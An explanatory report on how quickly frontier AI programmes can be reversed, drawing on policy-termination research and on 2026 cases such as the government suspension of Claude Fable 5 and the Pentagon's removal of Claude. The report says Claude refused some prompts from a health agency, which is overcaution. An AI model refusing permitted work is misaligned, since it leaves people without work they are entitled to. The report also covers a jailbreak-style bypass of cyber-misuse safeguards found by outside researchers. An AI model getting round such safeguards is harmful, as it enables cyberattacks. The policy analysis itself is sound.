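# How fast governments and companies can scale back frontier AI after politics turns against it

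## What it means to reverse an AI programme, and how to time it

In AI policy, a reversal is a decision to stop, shrink or remove an AI system or programme that was running or had official approval, together with the work of carrying out that decision. Governments can reverse a programme by order, by statute or by withholding money. Companies can switch off a product, halt a project or stop serving a customer. Reversal has become a practical question because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are now used in offices, schools and armed forces, and some voters and officials want some of those uses to end. How quickly that can happen depends on what has to stop and who relies on it.

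To train a frontier model, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, both American companies, runs thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. This produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Most developers keep the weights on machines they own or rent and answer customers' requests over the internet, so customers never hold a copy. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model. A deployment is an AI system that customers, officials or soldiers already use. A programme is a funded effort to build, train or buy such systems, including the data centres it needs. A government or company can stop a deployment without cutting back the programme behind it.

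### Four things to measure

At least four separate facts describe the reversal of an AI programme, though news reports tend to call it a "ban" and give one figure for how long it took. Decision time runs from the event or vote that turned politics against a system to a binding decision to stop it. Stopping time runs from that decision to the end of use. The third fact is substitution, meaning whether the same work carried on with another supplier, agency or model. The fourth is how long the stop held before somebody undid it.

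In an invented example, a tax ministry uses an AI model to choose which returns its staff should audit. On 1 March a newspaper shows that the model picks out single parents far more often than other people. On 5 March the minister promises parliament a ban, but signs nothing. A law against using the model takes effect on 30 May, and the last regional office disconnects it on 14 July. On 1 August another company's model starts ranking the same tax returns. The next winter a new majority repeals the law, and on 1 February the ministry switches the old model back on.

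Decision time in this case was 90 days and stopping time was 45. Substitution was complete, and the stop held for 202 days. A journalist could accurately report that the ban took four days (counting to the promise), three months (to the law) or four and a half months (to the last office stopping). A single parent might reply that software stopped choosing whom to audit for only eighteen days in July.

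Decision time is the least precise of these numbers, because opinion often sours over years and choosing a starting event is partly a matter of judgement. Naming the event lets readers who prefer another one recalculate. The end point is clearer, because a decision is binding once the people who run the system would break a law, an order, a contract or their employer's instruction by carrying on. Much of the delay before that moment comes from veto points, which are people or bodies whose refusal is enough to block or delay a reversal, such as a second legislative chamber, a president or a court. If a court suspends a decision after it has been made, that delay counts as stopping time.

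### The levers

Stopping times differ so much partly because the levers do different things.

- A government can order a provider to stop serving a model. Customers reach the model through the provider's machines, so one company can cut them all off at once. The order cannot recall weights that the developer has already published, and unless it says more, the developer may go on training the next model.
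- A customer or a supplier can end a contract. This stops one buyer's use and nobody else's, and it may miss the same model inside another contractor's product. There can be legal claims too. Carhart (1975), in *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law*, pointed out that people who made substantial changes on the strength of a government programme's promises, by starting job training for instance, may have rights to protect even without a bargained contract.
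- A legislature can pass a spending ban, a clause in a funding law that forbids public money for a named purpose.
- An official body can change a product's legal status, by striking it off an approved list or making optional what was compulsory. In the United States a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that a supplier endangers government systems, allows agencies to exclude the supplier's products. A change of status seldom switches anything off by itself. Use falls as buyers respond, and some buyers need not respond at all.
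- Planning and environmental authorities can refuse permits for data centres, one at a time or through a moratorium, a ban on new approvals or activity for a stated period. Refusals limit future capacity. They do not close a running data centre, and they often spare exempted projects, the ones that already had approval or were under way. A developer can also try the next county.
- A developer can halt its own training. It needs nobody else's consent, which makes this potentially the quickest lever of all. But the models it has already released keep running, its competitors keep training, and it can start again when it likes.

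A spending ban binds officials who spend public money. It can end a government research programme or stop a ministry from buying a model, and legislators can attach it to a funding bill that has to pass anyway. Under the broadest ban, a company that funds its training with money from investors and customers would lose the government's business but could keep training. To stop private training, a legislature has to prohibit it or require a licence, and a bill of that kind has to get past every veto point. Even within government, a spending ban can be narrow. A clause that covers one agency's budget may leave another agency free to do the same work, and a clause in an annual funding law normally lapses unless legislators renew it.

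### Why governments seldom end things

Political scientists began seriously studying how public programmes end in the 1970s. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, started from the common opinion that government agencies rarely end, and compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended. Whether an agency survives depends on politics. The coalition that created it keeps defending it, while the opponents who failed to prevent its creation wait for a chance to destroy it. If that is right, decision times should run to years or decades, and most unpopular programmes should survive.

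Lewis thinks that Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they are. Comparing two dates half a century apart leaves out every agency that was both created and ended in between, and these are the fragile ones. Lewis followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251, or about 60%, had ended by the close of 1997. He then estimated what affects the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as it was under divided government. A complete swing, from unified control by one party to unified control by the other, more than tripled it. Agencies with a basis in statute were about half as likely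 to end as agencies that the executive had set up on its own.

This makes Kaufman's prediction more useful. Programmes can last for years and then end quickly after an election, especially when the winners hold every veto point and the programme rests on an executive decision. However, Lewis's model estimates the yearly risk that an agency ends, so it bears on decision time and not on how long a closure took once ordered. His definition of an ending is also broad enough to include agencies that lost their name, location and function while staff and some tasks continued elsewhere. In the mid-1990s, for example, a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and work moved into the US Geological Survey,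 the third target, which survived. Two of the three agencies would count as closed, but only one had most of its work stopped.

This kind of substitution seems to be normal. *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, an article in *Policy Sciences*, calls it *policy succession* and argues that most terminations lead to a replacement policy, so research on termination alone is partly misdirected. For AI, the date one model was shut down may therefore be weak evidence that the activity people objected to has ended.

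Other writers asked why the decision to end a programme is so hard. Eugene Bardach, in a 1976 article on termination as a political process, stressed how fiercely people resist losing a programme. Politicians gain little from taking them on. He distinguished endings that come with a bang, through one authoritative decision after a long struggle, from endings that come with a whimper, as budgets shrink. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, called termination "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult" that scholars had few instances to study. His 1978 follow-up, *Public policy termination*, distinguished ending a government function from ending an organisation, a distinction the Interior Department case shows to be useful.

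DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, named cost, inefficiency and ideology as the reasons programmes are finally ended, and judged ideology the most important. Two decades after his first paper, in *Afterward*, deLeon (1997) still found termination hard because "strange bedfellows" with separate interests join forces to prevent it. Bardach and deLeon together predict that the decision to end a programme will take a long time, and will come when the people in charge change rather than when an evaluation comes back negative. Stopping can still be quick once the decision is made, because there may be little left to do but turn the programme off.

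### Why technologies get harder to stop

The research on agencies largely takes a programme's defenders as given. Two other theories try to explain how those defenders accumulate, and in both the key variable is the system's age.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life people could control it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that groups with an interest in the technology's continuance grow up around it and obstruct control. Both decision time and stopping time should therefore lengthen as a deployment spreads. To avoid the dilemma, Collingridge recommended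 keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. By that standard, a finished data centre should be about the hardest thing in AI to reverse.

Parson accepts the tension but denies that it is crippling. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most strongly, yet Parson counts its safety record as a success. One reason he gives is that the risks sat in a small number of facilities with technically competent operators. This conflicts with the advice about small units. Concentration makes a technology expensive to abandon, but it also means that an authority has only a few operators to deal with. The comparison is limited because Parson is writing about managing risk, not about shutting things down. Still, frontier models look concentrated in his sense when a handful of companies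 serve them from their own machines, but not when their weights are published. Parson's list of hard cases includes technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI fairly well.

Pierson (2000), *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the most careful account of entrenchment. A process has increasing returns when each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one black and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. With *r* red and *b* black balls, the chance of drawing red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), which starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one red draw and 3/4 after a second. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, another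 draw changes the proportion by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the final proportion depends mostly on the chance results of the early draws.

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur. Large set-up costs give people a reason to keep using what they have already paid for. Users get better with practice. A system is worth more when others use compatible ones. And people back whichever option they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson then argues that change is harder in politics than in markets. The disadvantages of switching come immediately and the benefits come later, often when somebody else is in office, so a politician facing re-election has good reason to leave things alone. Lawmakers also make their rules hard to undo in order to bind their successors. The owners of a firm face fewer of these obstacles, since lines of authority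 are clear and they can generally reorganise the firm as they choose.

It follows that early reversals should be easier and faster than late ones, and that companies should reverse course faster than governments. Pierson adds in a footnote that governments can sometimes force a jump from one path to another when switching costs are low and the main difficulty is getting everyone to switch together, as when Britain adopted the metric system. An office that can switch its software to a rival's model may be in roughly this position. If so, a third prediction is that stops should be fastest where a substitute is available, and a fast stop will often mean that the work continued with the substitute.

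Some evidence doesn't fit the rule that older programmes are harder to reverse. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that a US agency's risk of termination rises at first and peaks about five years after the agency starts work. This fits Collingridge's early phase, when nobody yet knows enough to object, better than a pure urn model, in which leaving is easiest on the first day. The five-year figure is of doubtful relevance to a technology whose products turn over in months. Carpenter and Lewis also found the risk lower under divided government and, more surprisingly, under high deficits, so a shortage of money may threaten an unpopular programme less than one would expect.

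### The eight cases

Eight cases between 2002 and 2026 test these predictions. They were chosen to differ in who decided and in what had to stop, from a model in service to buildings that did not yet exist. They are not a random sample. Nearly all of them ended in a stop or restriction, and AI deployments that survived opposition are missing, as they are from studies of cancelled public-sector systems. Kaufman's lists made agencies look more durable than they were. These cases are biased towards making AI programmes look easier to stop than they are, so they can't be used to estimate how often a backlash succeeds.

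Voters or legislators drove four of the cases: the defunding of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance programme, in 2003; South Korea's reversal on AI textbooks; the data-centre moratoria of 2026 in New York, Texas and local ballots; and the pause bill now before the US Congress. Executive officials drove two: the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the removal of Claude from the US military the same year. Companies made the decision themselves in the other two. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026 over safety concerns, and Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025 withdrew from military work under pressure largely from employees and the press. The four cases that voters or legislators did not drive are poor evidence on decision time under public pressure, but much better evidence on stopping time, because disconnecting a model takes the same engineering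 whoever gives the order.

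## A frontier model switched off by government order: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night no customer anywhere could use it, because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep it from foreign nationals. The order came from a handful of executive officials responding to a security concern, not to public opinion, about a day after another company had raised the concern with them. The case is useful mainly because the time it took to shut off the model is known almost to the minute.

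### From complaint to shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials suggested that he take it to Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

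A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists Anthropic's suspension notice at the equivalent of 8:50 pm in Washington. Amazon's cloud division posted a notice at about 9:26 pm, if the timestamp in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) is in universal time.

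*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's blog post named after Anthropic's own, contains the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 pm, but the request at 9:59 pm failed. Stopping time for this user was therefore 4 hours and 38 minutes, and press accounts agree that access ended at about ten. Since the suspension notice came at 8:50 pm, the disconnection itself may have taken little more than an hour.

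The government took about a day to decide, counting from Jassy's conversation with Bessent. But Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and counting from then gives a longer decision time.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everybody

Under the deemed-export rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter required a licence for these releases as well as for exports abroad, so without one Anthropic could not serve a customer in Toronto or a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco. The restriction also covered the company's own foreign staff.

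Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off everyone. A provider that already verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not demand a general shutdown, although one was demanded on the 1 pm call, if Anthropic's source is right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials chose the export rule knowing that the company could comply only by withdrawing the model, which is a plausible guess about their motive.

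Sessions using Fable 5 that evening ended with an error. New sessions opened on the user's chosen default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that the order did not cover, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*. Programs that called Fable 5 directly had to be changed by hand. In Willison's log, the error message recommends Opus 4.8 but the request still fails, so somebody had to change the model's name in the program. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to search for indirect calls as well, in internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, because some software adopts the newest model automatically.

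IsDown's log also shows higher error rates on Opus 4.8 from about 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access. A rush of users switching from Fable 5 could explain this, but the log lists no cause and shows similar errors on other days that week.

Other models were a nearly complete substitute for ordinary work, since most customers could go back to one that had been good enough the week before. Security teams had more reason to complain. More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives protested in a letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

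### The letter and the law behind it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It was an *is-informed letter*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, privately and without prior public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

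Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why these two models posed it.

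Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect. The letter gave it a procedure for applying for a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters such as Lutnick's don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). On 18 June four House members, two from each party, had already asked whether the department had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act, though they had no power to block the order. In the same letter, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether anyone had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

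On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The suit depends largely on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The regulations also exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. But that closely resembles reconstructing source code from compiled software, which the rules tolerate.

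Mayer Brown adds that the bureau's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and that a bill to extend the law to remote access was still pending in Congress. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the department's position, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might qualify. That would support controlling those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

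These doubts did not slow the shutdown. Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong and argued against it afterwards. No one could veto the order between Lutnick signing it and customers losing the model, and a court could only have helped those customers after that loss.

### What the two sides disputed

Anthropic said on 12 June that the reported bypass was narrow and did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would prevent every frontier developer from releasing new models, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that resist every bypass. It later reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. If so, other models with the worrying capability remained on sale after the order.

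Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large financial stake in the results, but outside experts also backed the company. The executives' letter said that no real risk justified the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

Officials complained at least as much about the company's conduct. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one said the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another said the company knew users might get past the safeguards and distributed the model anyway. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the launch. Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the letter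 and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Given the dates, officials must have done that evaluation either in about a day or before Amazon's complaint reached them. They may have done it earlier, since the government had tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic was also in court over the Pentagon's exclusion of its products, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

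Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment. It wants Congress to write the power into a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has only blunt tools for dealing with a security concern and no trusted, standard way of evaluating one. A fairer process would probably be slower. Lutnick's decision was quick partly because it involved none of the notice, published evidence and outside review that the critics ask for. A statute could avoid some of the delay by allowing an emergency stop with a prompt hearing afterwards.

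### The terms of return

On the first night, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security systems. But the published terms concerned changes at Anthropic. The company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by the next day, but talks continued daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

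On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein had warned that restricting foreign employees could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

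Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published list includes early access for government testers to new models and their safeguards, rapid warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work already under way, but the government still gained more from the shutdown than one repaired safeguard. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has tools to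 limit a model's distribution if they stay outside the voluntary testing scheme the president set up in June.

### Why a few hours were enough

Fable 5's weights were on computers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the Commerce Department had to write only to Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse requests on its own service and ask its partners to do the same. Nobody had to collect or delete anything on a customer's premises. The shutdown also left the weights intact, so Anthropic could restore the model within a day of the controls ending.

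The shutdown was easier because Fable 5 was only three days old and the older model was still running alongside it. Collingridge and Pierson would both expect such an early reversal to be easy. If customers had spent two years building software around a model, its provider could refuse requests just as fast, but the damage would be far greater and officials would face more pressure not to give the order. The case is therefore good evidence about how a provider can switch off a model, but weak evidence about the effects of entrenchment.

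If the model's weights had been published, the same letter would have come too late to shut it down. The government could have told an American developer to take down its download page and pursued companies that hosted the model in the United States. But it could not have recalled the copies already on other people's machines, many of them abroad, or even located them all.

Withdrawing a hosted model has a limited effect because open models of similar ability tend to follow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, permanently withdrawing a new hosted model would hold back its level of ability for about four months from its release. The Fable 5 controls lasted about a seventh of that time. The four-month figure is an average, and the lag could be longer or shorter for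 a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. Withdrawal might also lengthen the lag a little, since developers can't distil a model they can't query.

Shutting down a model by government order may also push customers toward models that are harder for the government to shut down. According to an article in Lawfare, after the shutdown the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to adopt open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Both companies were promoting themselves, and their advertisements don't show that many customers moved. But a customer that runs an open model on its own machines can keep running it whatever the Commerce Department orders the developer to do.

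## Removing a model from the military: Claude and the Pentagon, 2026

In 2026, the US military took about seven months to stop using Claude models after the president ordered it to. Anthropic's customers lost a different Claude model, Fable 5, in under five hours the same year. Disconnecting the software was probably no harder for the military, but the Pentagon wanted Claude's work to continue, went to war with Iran the day after the order, and had almost nothing else that could run on the same classified networks.

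### Two limits and "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, a national security version, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's new in-house AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones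 on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect people less than it seems to. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

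The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights. It argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had a more practical worry. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on secure military networks, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic calls the question routine. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Michael took it as a warning that a guardrail or a refusal could stop the software during the next raid, when the Pentagon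 had no alternative.

According to the court record, Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

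On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with the department. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating the company as both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

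At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation within hours. The decision took three days from the ultimatum, or about eight weeks from the raid on Venezuela.

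The executive branch drove this case, without a vote in Congress or a public campaign against Claude. In a Morning Consult poll from that week, cited in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, half of nearly 2,000 adults agreed that the government's move set a dangerous precedent. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Hegseth testify but could not block the order.

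### Civilian agencies stop within days

The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. On the evening of the order, the department's deputy chief AI officer told staff that the department would disable the service and keep their chat histories. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing deals for the whole government, removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers and from a platform for testing AI models.

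By Monday 2 March, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had also announced they were dropping Claude. The State Department moved its in-house chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). GPT-4.1 was almost a year old, so the State Department seems to have put speed ahead of quality. Health officials pointed their staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

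These offices could stop using Claude within a weekend because they mostly used it as a general assistant and already had permission to use its competitors. The president had ordered agencies to stop "immediately", and at least one did so the same evening, but others moved more slowly or did nothing. Nearly 20 gave FedScoop no answer on the first night. Six months later, the California court ruled in favour of several agencies that Anthropic had sued, because they had taken either no relevant action against the company or only interim measures.

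In March, Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, suspended the civilian ban with a preliminary injunction. Agencies could then go back to using Claude, but they were not required to.

### A deadline that moved twice

Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo that turned his announcement into instructions for commanders. It allowed 180 days from that date, which moved the deadline to 2 September.

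*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) describes the terms. Officials had to prioritise systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify by day 180 that they had complied. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative. Units seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

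On 2 April Davies signed a second, almost identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. One important difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that the April memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin's injunction is a likely reason, because it had just blocked one of the department's two designations of the company, and an order that did not mention the designation would be easier to defend. If so, the lawsuit added 27 days to the timetable but did not stop the removal.

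The instructions then moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, eleven weeks after Davies's first memo. The order was less than a page long, and nobody has explained the delay. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory formally asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the requirement from this notice had 54 days to comply with an order issued 132 days before the notice.

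On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the work involving Palantir had moved "months ago". On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

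Nobody outside the department has confirmed the exact end date. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the matter who say the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran in the week beginning 28 September, a day before the deadline. If they are right, the department stopped between 213 and 220 days after Trump's order. The BBC said it was unclear why the Pentagon had overrun its original date in late August. The restarted clock explains most of the delay, and the department was at most a few days late for the revised deadline.

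The same sources describe Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates for the Pentagon. This seems to contradict Michael's "months ago", but the two accounts may be compatible, because it is unclear from the report whether Maven was among the systems still using Claude in the last week. Michael had led the department's side of the dispute and had an interest in describing a smooth transition. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements in early June, so the move was probably not complete before the summer.

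The department's statement also leaves out how many exemptions Davies granted. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, had told Alper in March that he expected a flurry of exemption requests. Read literally, the statement means no exemption was still in use by 5 October, but one sentence is weak evidence about every office in an organisation as large as the Pentagon.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

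In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine estimates that it takes minutes, so turning Claude off did not require seven months. The department could presumably have disconnected Claude on the night of the order, as some civilian agencies began to do, but it chose to keep Claude running until a replacement was ready. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

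This case also differed from the Fable 5 case in who could turn the model off. Claude Gov ran inside the government's secure environment, and the government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no back door into it. A letter to Anthropic was enough to shut off Fable 5, but the Pentagon had to give orders to its own commanders and contractors to get Claude off military systems.

Those commanders had good reason to delay. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only frontier model allowed to run on the department's classified networks. A source told CBS News that its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, looking for patterns and summarising findings. Analysts also used Claude in Maven, which grew out of the drone-footage project that Google decided to leave in 2018. They combined satellite images and drone video, then passed the data to Claude and other language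 models to identify possible targets. Officials also used Maven to write one-page briefs for their superiors. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so the phase-out began just as demand for this work rose sharply. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools.

Security approval was probably the slowest step for a newcomer. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it was cleared to support top-secret projects. Any replacement had to pass its own reviews before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system can take months. Engineers then had to replace Claude with the new model separately in each piece of software.

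The people using Claude also had to adjust. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and analysts who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. During the changeover, analysts might keep looking for Claude's old errors and miss the new model's different ones. The staff who had built the most elaborate routines around Claude had the most to relearn. A unit can meet its deadline by certifying that it has stopped using Claude, long before its analysts are as good with the replacement.

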